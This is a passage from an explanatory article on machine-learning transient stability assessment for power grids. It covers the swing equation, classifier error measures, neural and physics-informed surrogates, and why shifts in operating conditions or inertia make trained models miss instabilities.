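# Machine-learning transient stability assessment for power grids: reliability when operating conditions shift

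## What is transient stability, and how is it checked?

Transient stability is the ability of a power grid to keep its generators turning in step with one another after a large disturbance, such as a short circuit on a transmission line. Grid operators want to know beforehand which disturbances their system would survive. The standard method is to simulate each disturbance on a computer, but on a large grid this takes too long to do for every case that matters. Since the 1970s and 1980s, researchers have proposed running simulations in advance, training a machine-learning model on the results, and using the model to judge new cases within milliseconds. *Recent Developments in Machine Learning for Energy Systems Reliability Management*, a review by Duchesne, Karangelos and Wehenkel, found many academic papers on the idea but only a few real-world applications. One difficulty is that a model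 learns from a fixed set of conditions, while the load, generation and layout of a grid keep changing. If the model then labels an unstable case as stable, the result can be a blackout.

### How generators stay in step

Most electricity comes from synchronous generators, heavy rotating machines driven by steam, gas or water turbines. In normal operation they all turn at the same electrical speed, 50 cycles per second on a 50 Hz grid. The turbine pushes the rotor forward with mechanical power, and the grid holds it back by drawing electrical power. While the two balance, the speed is constant and the angles between rotors stay fixed. *Transient stability analysis and improvement* (Van Cutsem, 2019) defines synchronism as this state of constant angles.

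A short circuit upsets the balance. The voltage near the fault collapses, so a nearby generator can deliver much less power to the grid, or none, while its turbine keeps driving it with the same power. The surplus speeds up the rotor, and its angle moves ahead of the other generators' rotors. Protective equipment opens circuit breakers to disconnect the faulted line, typically after about 0.1 seconds. Power can then flow again, though usually through a weaker network. If the rotor has not gained too much speed, the grid pulls it back and it settles after some swings. Otherwise the generator loses synchronism, usually within a few seconds of the fault.

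Protection disconnects a generator that has fallen out of step, to save it from damage. Customers may notice a problem before then, because large angle swings cause long voltage dips. The rest of the grid loses that generator's power, and other equipment may disconnect in turn. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) describes cascades so fast that small differences in the timing of protection determine which equipment trips next and how far the outage spreads. It also notes that a growing share of blackouts unfolded in minutes or even seconds, which leaves operators little chance to intervene.

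### The swing equation and the equal-area criterion

The simplest case to calculate is a single generator on a grid so large that its voltage and frequency do not react to what the generator does. The swing equation describes the motion of the rotor:

(2H/ω) · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Here δ is the rotor's angle relative to the grid, in radians, and ω is the normal electrical speed, 2π × 50 or about 314 radians per second. Pm is the mechanical power coming in and Pe is the electrical power going out. Engineers express both "per unit", as multiples of a chosen base power. The inertia constant H, in seconds, is the energy stored in the rotating parts at normal speed divided by that base power. The equation is Newton's second law for a rotating body. Surplus power accelerates the rotor, and a larger H reduces the acceleration.

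The electrical output depends on the angle:

Pe = Pmax sin δ

Before the fault, the rotor sits at the angle δ0, where its power output equals its power input. If it moves a little ahead, the output rises and pulls it back. Beyond 90 degrees, the output falls as the angle grows, and at π − δ0 it equals the input again. A rotor that passes this point receives more power than it can send out, so it accelerates again and loses synchronism.

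Multiplying the swing equation by the rotor's speed relative to the grid and integrating gives an energy balance. On a graph of power against angle, the area between Pm and the output curve during the fault is the kinetic energy the rotor gains. The area between the output curve and Pm after the fault, up to π − δ0, is the most energy the grid can absorb. Under the equal-area criterion, the generator keeps synchronism if the first area is smaller than the second. The critical clearing time is the fault duration at which the two areas are equal.

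Take a generator on a 50 Hz grid with a peak transfer Pmax of 2.0 per unit and H of 5 seconds. Assume that it can send out no power at all during the fault and that the network afterwards is the same as before. If the fault ends at the angle δc, the rotor has gained the energy Pm(δc − δ0), and the grid can absorb Pmax(cos δc + cos δ0) − Pm(π − δ0 − δc). Setting the two equal, and using the fact that Pm = Pmax sin δ0, gives the critical angle:

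cos δc = (π − 2δ0) sin δ0 − cos δ0

The acceleration during the fault is constant, so the angle grows with the square of the time, and the rotor reaches δc after

t = √(4H(δc − δ0)/(ωPm))

| Load Pm (per unit) | Starting angle δ0 | Critical angle δc | Critical clearing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23.6° | 89.4° | 0.30 s |
| 1.0 | 30.0° | 79.6° | 0.23 s |
| 1.2 | 36.9° | 71.8° | 0.18 s |

A heavier load hurts in two ways, since the rotor starts closer to the point of no return and also accelerates faster. Suppose the main protection fails and slower backup equipment clears the fault after 0.25 seconds. The generator survives at a load of 0.8 and loses synchronism at 1.2, although the fault is the same in every respect. (The time also varies with the square root of H, so lower inertia shortens it.)

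A tiny difference in the length of an interruption can decide whether a generator stays in step. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, a chapter of an Indian engineering course, works through a similar generator with a load of 0.9 and H of 4 seconds. The generator stays in step after an interruption of 0.2530 seconds but loses step after one of 0.2531 seconds.

The critical clearing time also depends on the network that remains after the fault. In *Stability of Power Systems*, Ghandhari (2021) calculates a case with a load of 1.0 per unit and two parallel lines, one of which the breakers open to clear the fault. Losing that line lowers the peak transfer from 1.79 to 1.26 per unit. The critical clearing time is then 107 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin over a typical clearing time of 100 milliseconds. If both lines stayed in service, the formulas above would give about 190 milliseconds.

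### What operators have to check

The operating condition is the grid's steady state before a disturbance: the loads, the output of each generator, the voltages, and the flows on the lines. The topology is the set of lines, transformers and other equipment connected at that moment. A contingency is a specified disturbance that the grid may have to survive, such as a short circuit on a line followed by the disconnection of that line. As the worked example shows, whether the grid survives a contingency depends on the operating condition and the topology. For each contingency, a security boundary divides the conditions under which the grid survives from those under which it does not.

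Most operators follow the N-1 criterion, which Ghandhari describes as requiring the system to remain secure after the unplanned loss of an important generator or transmission facility. After such a loss, operators normally have 15 to 20 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could withstand another one. The criterion does not cover simultaneous outages of several elements, which are rarer but, as Sabot and colleagues note, have caused many blackouts.

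Transient stability assessment is one part of dynamic security assessment, which checks whether the grid can get through the whole transition from its state before a contingency to a stable state after it. Static security assessment checks only the end state, looking for problems such as overloaded lines. When a dynamic check fails, the usual preventive remedy is to lower the output of the generators at risk. This widens the stability margin but raises costs if the replacement power is more expensive.

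### Simulation and its cost

The equal-area criterion strictly applies only to one machine connected to a large grid, or to two machines connected to each other. A national grid has many more machines, along with voltage regulators, turbine controls, motors, protection and, increasingly, the power electronics of wind and solar plants. Engineers have extended the energy argument to many machines by comparing the energy when the fault is cleared with a critical value. Birchfield (2025), in *Energy Methods for Stability Analysis*, recommends this method for fast screening but notes that the critical energy is hard to compute and that the method limits how detailed the grid model can be.

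Time-domain simulation has no such restriction and is the reference method. Engineers describe the generators and their controls with differential equations and the network with algebraic ones. The computer starts from the operating condition, applies the fault, and solves all the equations together in small time steps, changing the network when the breakers open. After several simulated seconds, a simple test on the resulting curves shows whether the system stayed stable. For example, Bellizio, Bugaje and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Machine Learning conclusions for securing Low Inertia systems*, simulated ten seconds and counted a case as secure if the angles of every pair of generators stayed less than 180 degrees apart.

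Simulation is quick on small test grids. In *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026), a ten-second simulation took 3 to 5 seconds on one processor core for grids of 4 to 48 generators. A learned model took 3 to 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor. This thousandfold difference is partly due to the hardware. When the comparison allowed for 24 cores for the simulation and batches of cases for the model, the model was between 67 and more than 4,000 times faster.

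For large grids, researchers usually cite a figure from the French system, which Bellizio and colleagues give as 56 seconds. *Generating quality datasets for real-time security assessment* (Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac, 2023) treats the same number as an upper figure for a single assessment. At that rate, checking 1,000 contingencies for one operating condition takes more than 15 hours on one processor, and the condition will have changed long before then. The underlying study, *Implementation of a massively parallel dynamic security assessment platform for large-scale grids* (2016), used 10,000 processor cores. According to Sabot and colleagues, it covered 1,980 contingencies in each of 9,870 grid states, or almost 20 million simulations in 23 hours. That is roughly 42 seconds of processor time per simulation, fairly close to the 56. Nearly all of the contingencies were single outages, and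 a large set of double outages would have taken longer.

### How operators assess stability today

Control rooms have to work with less computing than that. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes a North American requirement for a real-time reliability assessment every 30 minutes. But according to Bellizio and colleagues, most real-time software checks only static security, and only for a shortlist of faults. For dynamic security, operators rely largely on rules that engineers prepared offline, which often limit the power flowing through part of the network.

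In 2021, most stability limits at ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, came from offline studies with conservative assumptions, because one limit had to cover many possible conditions (*IEEE Power & Energy Magazine*, 2021). ERCOT adjusts generation in real time to keep power flows below such limits. The major ones are among its ten worst bottlenecks and force it to hold back a good deal of wind and solar power.

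Online assessment replaces some of these tables with calculations based on the grid's current state. *Dynamic Security Analysis of Power Systems by a Sampling-Based Algorithm* (2018) outlines the usual scheme, in which software takes real-time data, screens a list of contingencies, ranks them by potential harm, and simulates only the selected ones in full. ERCOT runs online assessments every ten minutes. In November 2024 it added an online tool for transient stability, which calculates only some of the limits.

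Slides from FERC (2020), the US energy regulator, describe how online assessment at BC Hydro in western Canada updates a table every four minutes to determine which generators the grid would disconnect automatically after a fault. The slides also list users of online dynamic assessment in several other countries, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and China. The listed users don't necessarily assess transient stability. ERCOT is on the list, but its online tool covered only voltage stability at the time.

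### Learned classifiers and their two errors

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here stable and unstable. It can be one of several kinds of model, from a decision tree to a neural network. Its input is a description of the grid, such as voltages and power flows. Engineers use simulation to label each training case as stable or unstable, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. Engineers then test the model on cases kept out of the training, called test data.

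A good test score applies to cases like those in the test. Bellizio and colleagues generated 10,000 operating conditions for each of their grids. In the grid with 68 buses (the nodes where lines, loads and generators meet), they varied the loads by up to 10% around their nominal values. The training and test cases both came from that range, so the scores measure performance only within it.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A missed instability is an unstable case that the model labels stable. This is the more dangerous error, because the operator sees no reason to act. A false alarm is a stable case that the model labels unstable. The operator then either changes the generation schedule unnecessarily, which costs money, or runs a simulation to check, which takes computing time.

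The most familiar measure of performance, accuracy, is the share of all answers that are correct, and it treats both errors alike. That is misleading when instability is rare. Suppose that 100 cases in 10,000 are unstable. A "model" that answers "stable" every time is right in 9,900 cases. Compare it with a real classifier that catches 95 of the 100 unstable cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the stable ones:

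| | Always "stable" | Real classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Missed instabilities | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 495 |
| Recall | 0% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 95% |

Recall is the share of unstable cases that the model catches. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of stable cases that the model labels correctly, so both classes count equally, however rare one is. The real classifier is less accurate but clearly the better choice. Five out of six of its alarms are false, but that may be tolerable. At 56 seconds each, simulating all 590 alarms would take about 9 hours of processor time, compared with 156 hours for all 10,000 cases.

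Published accuracy figures can mislead when most operating conditions are secure. Bellizio and colleagues report 91.5% accuracy for a decision tree on their 68-bus grid, but about 90% of the operating conditions were secure, so always answering "secure" would have been almost as accurate. The tree's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was much lower at 77.1%.

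The F1 score can also mislead when most conditions are insecure. In a version of the same grid where wind farms replaced a quarter of the thermal generation, only about 10% of conditions were secure, and the tree reached 89.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 94.5%. Always answering "insecure" would have given about 90% accuracy and an F1 score of about 95%. On either grid, always giving the same answer results in a balanced accuracy of 50%.

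## How does a learned model judge stability?

A learned model can predict stability in milliseconds because most of the computation, which goes into simulation and training, happens beforehand. When an operator later needs a prediction, the computer only evaluates a formula whose coefficients are already fixed.

Most studies train models on simulations because they lack historical data. Duchesne and colleagues point out that real records also consist mostly of stable cases, so they contain little information about where the security boundary lies.

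### Building the training data

A data set from Hydro-Québec's research institute illustrates the steps. *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment* (Suprême, de Montigny and Zinflou, 2026) presents 20,000 fault scenarios generated on a test grid with nine buses and three generators.

To sample operating conditions, the software scaled the loads in each scenario by a random factor between 0.60 and 1.25 and the planned generator outputs by a factor between 0.90 and 1.10. It then solved the power flow, the equations that give the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. One generator has to cover any remaining gap between generation and consumption. If that pushed it past its limits, the software shared the difference among the other generators and solved the equations again.

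The next step was time-domain simulation. Each scenario had a short circuit at one of fifteen places on the buses and lines, lasting between 0.08 and 0.45 seconds. The simulation recorded the angle and speed of every generator until two seconds after the fault began. Studies that label every contingency repeat this step for each one.

The label depends on Δδmax, the largest angle that opens up between any two generators during the simulation. Many studies convert it into a transient stability index:

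TSI = (360 − |Δδmax|) / (360 + |Δδmax|)

The angle is in degrees, and some authors multiply the result by 100. The index is 1 if the rotors do not separate at all, 0 at a separation of 360 degrees, and negative beyond that.

Studies use different angle limits to separate stable cases from unstable ones. Yu, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Time-Adaptive Transient Stability Assessment System*, count a case as stable if the index is positive, which means a separation below 360 degrees. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Learning-Based Methods for Transient Stability Assessment*, chose 180 degrees to be more conservative, which corresponds to an index of one third. A case that peaks at 200 degrees and then recovers would be labeled stable in the first study and unstable in the second.

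The choice of threshold hardly matters in the Hydro-Québec data. Moving it from 180 to 360 degrees would change 30 of the 20,000 labels, because no scenario peaked between 184 and 486 degrees. But the generators in this grid model have no damping, so one that loses step keeps drifting away from the others. A more detailed model could produce more cases between the two thresholds.

A model has to combine many inputs to judge stability, because no single input determines the outcome. Of the 6,873 scenarios that started from normal voltages and line loadings, 3,501 became unstable. Faults lasting between about 0.18 and 0.35 seconds could leave the grid stable or unstable, depending partly on where they occurred.

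In about 35% of the unstable cases, the generators lost synchronism before the fault ended. A model that uses measurements taken after the fault has nothing left to predict in these cases, and Suprême and colleagues do not consider them physically meaningful for that purpose. Leaving such easy cases in the test data could inflate the model's measured accuracy.

### Training and use

Engineers first choose the model's inputs, called features. Wu and colleagues started with 13 features, including rotor angles and the power of each generator and load. They discarded those that were only weakly related to the outcome or largely duplicated another feature, which left five.

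The training algorithm then adjusts the model's coefficients to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Many classifiers output a probability p that the case is stable. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln p for a stable case and −ln(1 − p) for an unstable one. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the case is stable and 2.30 if it is unstable, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The algorithm averages the loss over the training cases and changes the coefficients in many small steps that lower the average.

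If unstable cases are rare, engineers can give them more weight in the loss or create more by interpolating between existing ones. Both methods reduce missed instabilities but usually cause more false alarms.

In the control room, software computes the same features from the latest data and runs the trained model on them. The software does not check whether the new case resembles the training cases unless engineers add that check.

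### Before the fault and after it

*Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (Sarajcev, Kunac and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into pre-fault and post-fault assessment, which differ in the information the model can use and in what operators can do with the result.

| | Pre-fault assessment | Post-fault assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the grid survive this contingency if it happened now? | Will the generators stay in step after the fault that has just occurred? |
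| Inputs | Loads, generator outputs, voltages and flows in the steady state | Voltages and angles measured during the first moments after the fault, sometimes with earlier ones |
| Time available | Minutes | A fraction of a second |
| Action | Preventive, such as changing the generation schedule | Corrective, such as automatically disconnecting generators or customers |

A pre-fault model has to cover contingencies that have not happened. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) write in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* that existing methods need a separate model for each contingency, which engineers have to train and maintain. They propose a single pretrained model that works from a small table of labelled examples. Other researchers group similar contingencies and train one network per group, or use the contingency as an input.

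Post-fault assessment relies on phasor measurement units, devices that record voltages and currents many times a second with clocks synchronised by GPS. The measurements reflect the fault and its location, so one model can cover many faults. But the decision comes too late for a human operator to act on, and a false alarm can cut off customers whose supply was never in danger.

### Trees and support vector machines

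A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flow on a certain line exceeds 300 megawatts. The training algorithm picks the question that best separates stable from unstable cases, divides the cases by their answers, and repeats this within each group. The answers for a new case place it in one of the final groups, and the tree gives it that group's majority label. Engineers can read the tree as a set of operating rules, and some researchers have built such rules into the software that schedules generation. Random forests combine the predictions of many trees, which usually improves accuracy but makes the rules much harder to read.

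A support vector machine treats each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It places a boundary between stable and unstable cases, as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The boundary can be curved if the method compares cases using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are.

Many of these older methods cannot work with raw measurements over time. Sarajcev and colleagues explain that, for post-fault assessment, engineers usually reduce each signal to two values, one from before the fault and one from after it. The model's input then shows how far a voltage has moved but not the path it took. Nearest-neighbour methods look up the most similar stored cases instead of learning a boundary between stable and unstable ones. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) examines this approach.

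### Networks that read measured trajectories

Neural networks can take a whole series of measurements as input. A convolutional network slides small filters along the data, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a sudden drop in voltage. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a probability that the grid will remain stable.

A recurrent network processes the measurements in order and carries a memory from one moment to the next. Yu and colleagues used a common version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates its memory C at each step:

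C(t) = f(t) · C(t−1) + i(t) · c(t)

Here c(t) is new information from the latest measurement. The factors f(t) and i(t), both between 0 and 1, set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The network calculates both factors from the data with coefficients it learned in training.

One system reads the voltage and angle at every bus once per cycle of the alternating current, and a neural network then outputs a number between 0 and 1. The system reports "stable" above 0.6 and "unstable" below 0.4. Otherwise it waits for another cycle, so it collects more data only in doubtful cases. On a 39-bus grid, it settled about two thirds of the test cases after one cycle and all of them within seven.

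Graph networks also use the layout of the grid. Each bus is a node with its own list of numbers, and each line is a link between two nodes. In every layer, the network updates each bus's numbers using those of its neighbours, so three layers can carry information across three lines. The connections are part of the input, so the same network can in principle handle a different layout.

Wang, Luo and colleagues, in *Transient Stability Assessment of Power Systems*, combined a graph network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer relates measurements from different moments to one another. The graph network then computes a weighted sum over each bus's neighbours. It calculates the weights from the measurements, so a neighbour's influence can vary greatly from case to case. The input covers 60 milliseconds after the fault, and the calculation takes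 about 30 milliseconds on the 39-bus grid, for a total of less than a tenth of a second. Generators typically take up to a few seconds to lose synchronism.

### Models that predict a margin

A regressor shows how close a case is to the stability boundary, which a yes-or-no answer does not. It predicts a quantity, often the critical clearing time, that engineers can compare with the time their protection needs to clear a fault. Each training value takes many simulations, because engineers find it by simulating a fault, lengthening or shortening it depending on whether the system stays stable, and repeating until the range of possible values is small enough.

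Wu and colleagues compared ten regressors on 1,489 cases covering ten contingencies on a nine-bus grid with added wind and solar generation. The models received only pre-fault values. Linear regression was off by 50 milliseconds on average and a random forest by 33. The best neural network was off by 9 milliseconds, or about 3%.

Average critical clearing times in this study ranged from 214 to 388 milliseconds, depending on the contingency. If protection clears the fault in 100 milliseconds, an error of 9 milliseconds is harmless when the true limit is 300 but could reverse the stability judgment when the limit is 105. Individual errors can also be larger than the average. One of the other good networks stayed within about 20 milliseconds in most of the examples shown, but missed by more on an extreme value.

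### Surrogates that replace the simulator

A surrogate predicts the whole trajectory of angles and speeds after a disturbance, and engineers can read the stability label from it as they would from a simulation. Schlegel, Taylor and Farrokhabadi (2025) note in *Operator Learning for Power Systems Simulation* that classifiers are not useful for designing controls, whereas a surrogate can replace the simulation for that task as well.

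Physics-informed neural networks include the grid's equations in their training. The network takes a time t and a description of the disturbance, and outputs the angles and speeds at that moment. Its loss has two main parts:

Loss = (average squared error against simulated points) + λ · (average squared violation of the equations)

To calculate the second part, the computer differentiates the network's output with respect to time and checks how well the result satisfies the swing equation. The factor λ sets the weight of this part. Since the check needs no simulated answer, engineers can apply it at any number of extra points and run fewer simulations.

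Training must make the predicted curve start from the right point as well as satisfy the equations. Stiasny, Misyris and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Transient Stability Analysis with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that always outputs a steady state, which satisfies the equations perfectly but may have nothing to do with the disturbance in question.

On a test grid with four generators, the network was about 50 times faster than a standard solver for predictions a few milliseconds ahead and up to 1,000 times faster for predictions two seconds ahead. The solver has to compute every step in between, while the network computes the result for the requested time directly.

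Faults are hard for physics-informed neural networks to model because rotor acceleration jumps when a fault starts or ends. *Event-Structured Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Differentiable Critical Clearing Boundaries* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one network for the period during the fault and another for the period after it, and forces the second to start exactly where the first ended. In a test with a line fault on a 30-bus grid, at severities that were not in the training data, the average error in the critical clearing time was 0.32 milliseconds, compared with 6.68 milliseconds for a single physics-informed network.

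That error is measured against the simplified equations that supplied the training data. The researchers also simulated the full network for other faults on the 9-bus and 30-bus grids. Compared with those simulations, the surrogate was off by about 13 and 4 milliseconds, respectively, almost the same as the simplified equations. Better training would hardly have helped, because most of the error came from the equations the surrogate had learned to imitate.

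Most of the speedup also came from simplifying the equations. Finding one critical clearing time on the 30-bus grid took 202 seconds with the full simulation and about one second with the simplified equations. The surrogate took 0.54 seconds on the same kind of processor and 0.08 seconds on a graphics processor. A small additional network that outputs the clearing time directly took 0.064 milliseconds, but its answers differed from the surrogate's by 2 to 4 milliseconds on average.

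Neural operators are surrogates that accept an entire input signal, such as the changing voltage at a generator's terminals. One widely used design, DeepONet, consists of two networks. The first turns the starting state and the input signal into coefficients b₁, b₂, and so on. The second turns the requested time into an equal number of values τ₁(t), τ₂(t), and so on. The prediction is the sum of their products:

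x(t) ≈ b₁τ₁(t) + b₂τ₂(t) + …

The second network in effect learns a set of basic curve shapes, and the first computes how much of each to use. In *Neural Operators for Power Systems*, Karampinis, Ellinas and colleagues (2025) trained this design on 1,000 simulated trajectories of a single generator and tested it on 100 more from the same range. Adding the physical equations to the loss reduced the largest error by more than a third. The operator was 30 to 40 times faster than the solver for one trajectory and more than 6,000 times faster for 1,000 trajectories. For the larger figure, the operator ran all the trajectories at once on a graphics processor, while the solver ran them one by one on a single processor core.

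### From decision trees to pretrained models

In 1989, Louis Wehenkel, a pioneer of this field and a co-author of the review by Duchesne and colleagues, published a framework for online transient stability assessment with two colleagues at the University of Liège. The framework built decision trees automatically from simulated cases. Other groups tried neural networks. *Artificial Neural Network For Transient Stability Assessment* (Shahzad, 2022) lists early applications, from the critical clearing times of a small test grid to the stability of a system with 53 generators.

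The platform of iTesla, a large European project, later used decision trees for online security assessment. Duchesne and colleagues counted 14 papers on machine learning for grid reliability in 2015 and 57 in 2018. More than half of the papers they found since 2000 concerned dynamic security assessment. Neural networks became the most common choice. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Power Systems* (2019) introduced physics-informed networks to the field. It reported good accuracy for a single stable swing, but also that unstable cases might need differently trained networks.

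Engineers train the newest models on varied data before adapting them to a particular task. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) uses a pretrained generative transformer to predict grid dynamics, and *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (2026) predicts how a trajectory continues from a short stretch of measurements. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (November 2026) trains a model on nine test grids and then adapts it to a tenth.

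### Accuracy under unchanged conditions

Learned models are often highly accurate when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Yu and colleagues' model correctly classified all 1,250 test cases on the 39-bus grid, after an average of 1.4 cycles, or about 24 milliseconds at 60 Hz. On a grid with 145 buses and 50 generators, it correctly classified 4,999 of 5,000 cases after about two cycles.

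Wang and colleagues reached 99.62% accuracy on the 39-bus grid. On a 145-bus grid with 50 generators, they compared several kinds of model on the same data, which had three stable cases for every unstable one. They report only accuracy, so the last column shows the worst case, in which every error is a missed instability.

| Model | Accuracy | Unstable cases missed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.16% | 27% |
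| Convolutional network | 93.32% | 27% |
| LSTM | 94.33% | 23% |
| Convolutional network designed for time series | 95.86% | 17% |
| Graph convolutional network | 97.08% | 12% |
| Transformer with graph convolution | 97.45% | 10% |
| Transformer with graph attention | 98.33% | 7% |

Models that use the layout of the grid rank higher. But scores are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the test data and the rules of the test as well as the type of model. The LSTM scored 94.33% here and 99.98% in the work of Yu and colleagues on a grid of the same size. Their system could wait for more data when its prediction was uncertain, and they generated their cases differently.

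Yu and colleagues simulated only three load levels, at 80%, 100% and 120% of the base load, and then assigned cases to training or testing at random. Almost any test case therefore closely resembles some training cases, with the same load level and perhaps the same faulted line but a slightly different clearing time. The test shows that the network can judge cases that fall between those it was trained on. Even for such cases, 1,250 correct answers in a row are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.24%.

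Other data sets have similar limits. Suprême and colleagues used the same topology and inertia in all 20,000 scenarios, so testing on a random split of their data cannot show how a model performs when either changes. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) notes that topologies, operating conditions and contingencies in operation may all differ considerably from those in the training data.

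Testing a model on simulated cases does not reveal errors in the simulator, since the same simulator produced the test labels. The popular 39-bus test grid represents part of New England, apparently as it was in the 1970s. According to Sarajcev and colleagues, test grids like this one rarely include the protection equipment that would act during a real disturbance, and few papers use measurements from operating grids. Duchesne and colleagues warn that if the simulated cases are too simple, a model can do very well on similar cases and badly in practice.

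Schlegel and colleagues showed how a gap in the training data can stay hidden. They trained three kinds of surrogate on a single generator connected to a large grid, using only disturbances after which the generator remained stable. The predictions were poor for disturbances large enough to cause instability. A random test split of the original data would have missed this failure because it would have contained only stable trajectories. When 20% of the training trajectories were unstable, all three surrogates could also predict unstable motion.

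## Why does a change in operating conditions make a model wrong?

A line outage or the shutdown of a power station can make a trained model wrong by moving the security boundary. The correct answer may then change even if every number in the model's input stays the same. If the boundary has not moved and the model has learned it correctly, the model can judge an unusual operating condition as well as a common one.

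### Three kinds of shift

X is the model's input, here the measured operating condition, and Y is the label, stable or unstable. P(X) describes how often each operating condition occurs, and P(Y given X) is the rule that links a condition to its outcome. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish three ways new data can differ from the training data. One is "prior probability shift", here a change in the share of unstable cases.

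| | What changes | What stays the same | Grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the range or mix of operating conditions | P(Y given X), the outcome for each condition | Load rises beyond the training range |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the outcome for each condition | Possibly P(X) | A line outage or a new control setting that is missing from the inputs |
| Changed share of unstable cases | P(Y), the share of each class | P(X given Y), what the cases in each class look like | A more stressed season |

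The single generator from the earlier worked example, with a peak transfer of 2.0 per unit and an inertia constant H of 5 seconds, illustrates covariate shift. It survives a 0.2-second fault at loads up to about 1.12. Suppose all the training loads lie between 0.6 and 1.0. Every training case is then stable, so a model that always predicts "stable" gets a perfect score, even on test data from the same range. If the load reaches 1.15 on a cold evening, the same fault throws the generator out of step, but the model still predicts "stable". The old training cases are still correct, so engineers can repair the model by adding simulations at higher loads to the training data.

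A change in the share of unstable cases can make a model's "stable" predictions less reliable even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of unstable cases and raises false alarms on 5% of stable ones. If the share of unstable cases rises from 5% to 20%, and the cases within each class look the same as before, neither rate changes. But in 10,000 cases, the classifier used to predict "stable" 9,050 times and was wrong 25 times, or 0.3%. Now it predicts "stable" 7,700 times and is wrong 100 times, or 1.3%.

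The model's probabilities also become inaccurate. When the share of unstable cases rises from 5% to 20%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of instability for every case by (20/80) / (5/95) = 4.75. A case with a predicted risk of 10% now has an actual risk of about 35%. González and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities cannot, in general, match the observed frequencies both before and after such a shift. Engineers who know the new share can correct the probabilities with the same formula.

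A real season of heavy demand seldom fits one row of the table. It brings more unstable cases, but the stable ones also have higher loads than before. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks cope with data that change over time, notes that the different forms of change rarely occur alone. Methods that assume only one form therefore need to tolerate some departure from that assumption. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a stability-monitoring method on a version of the assumption that the cases within each class keep the same characteristics. The method's decisions stayed correct as long as violations of the assumption were smaller than the safety margin.

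### The same load with half the inertia

Concept shift is harder to repair because some of the old training cases now have the wrong label. Suppose wind farms replace half of the rotating machines at the generator's site, so that H falls from 5 to 2.5 seconds while the power output stays the same. The critical clearing time varies with the square root of H, so it shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 at every load. At a load of 1.0, it drops from 0.23 to 0.17 seconds. The generator now survives the 0.2-second fault only up to a load of about 0.85.

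A model trained at the old inertia with load as its only input classifies every case with a load below 1.12 as stable. It was always right at the old inertia, but at the new inertia it misses every unstable case with a load between 0.85 and 1.12.

With loads spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.2, the share of unstable cases rises from 13% to 58%. The model still raises an alarm in only 13% of cases, so it detects fewer than one in four of the unstable ones, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. Control room operators would see nothing unusual, because the loads and the number of alarms are the same as before.

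More steady-state measurements at the generator would not help distinguish the two values of the inertia constant H. The rotor's starting angle depends on the load and the peak transfer but not on inertia, so the power, voltage and angle are the same for both values.

A weaker network is easier to detect. If the peak transfer falls from 2.0 to 1.6 per unit, with H still at 5 seconds, the load limit drops from 1.12 to 0.96. But the starting angle at a load of 1.0 also rises, from 30.0° to 38.7°. A model could use this difference if its inputs include the angle, but not if load is its only input. Bellizio and colleagues likewise say that voltage angles are useful inputs in larger grids because they carry information about the topology. Whether a change of topology counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on which measurements engineers choose.

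Inertia may also be detectable in data from a large grid, since the list of running power stations gives a good idea of it. But many models do not use that list. Arowolo and colleagues, for example, describe each bus by its voltage, angle and the net power flowing into the grid there. A wind farm and a steam turbine that deliver the same power at the same bus would look alike in this data.

### The formal argument

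Arowolo and colleagues state the problem in general terms. They write the true label as a function of two things:

Y = L(X, Φ)

X is the measured state before the fault. Φ is the scenario, which contains the network topology and fault details such as location, duration and the topology after protection clears the fault. Inertia and control settings also belong in Φ if they can vary, although the paper does not list them.

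Engineers usually train a model on data from one scenario, Φ0. Since Φ0 is the same in every training case, the label depends only on X, and with enough examples the model can approximate that relationship well. When the grid moves to another scenario, Φ1, the model still gives the answer for Φ0. Arowolo and colleagues describe its prediction error as "unbounded". They add that nobody can identify the new boundary without samples from the new scenario or further assumptions about cause and effect.

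The argument supports the claim that good performance at Φ0 puts no limit below 100% on the share of wrong answers at Φ1. This is narrower than the word "unbounded" suggests, because each stable-or-unstable answer is either right or wrong and the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 100%.

It is possible to write down a limit, but it contains a quantity that operators do not have. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, proved a bound of this form:

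new error ≤ old error + a · (covariate shift) + b · (concept shift)

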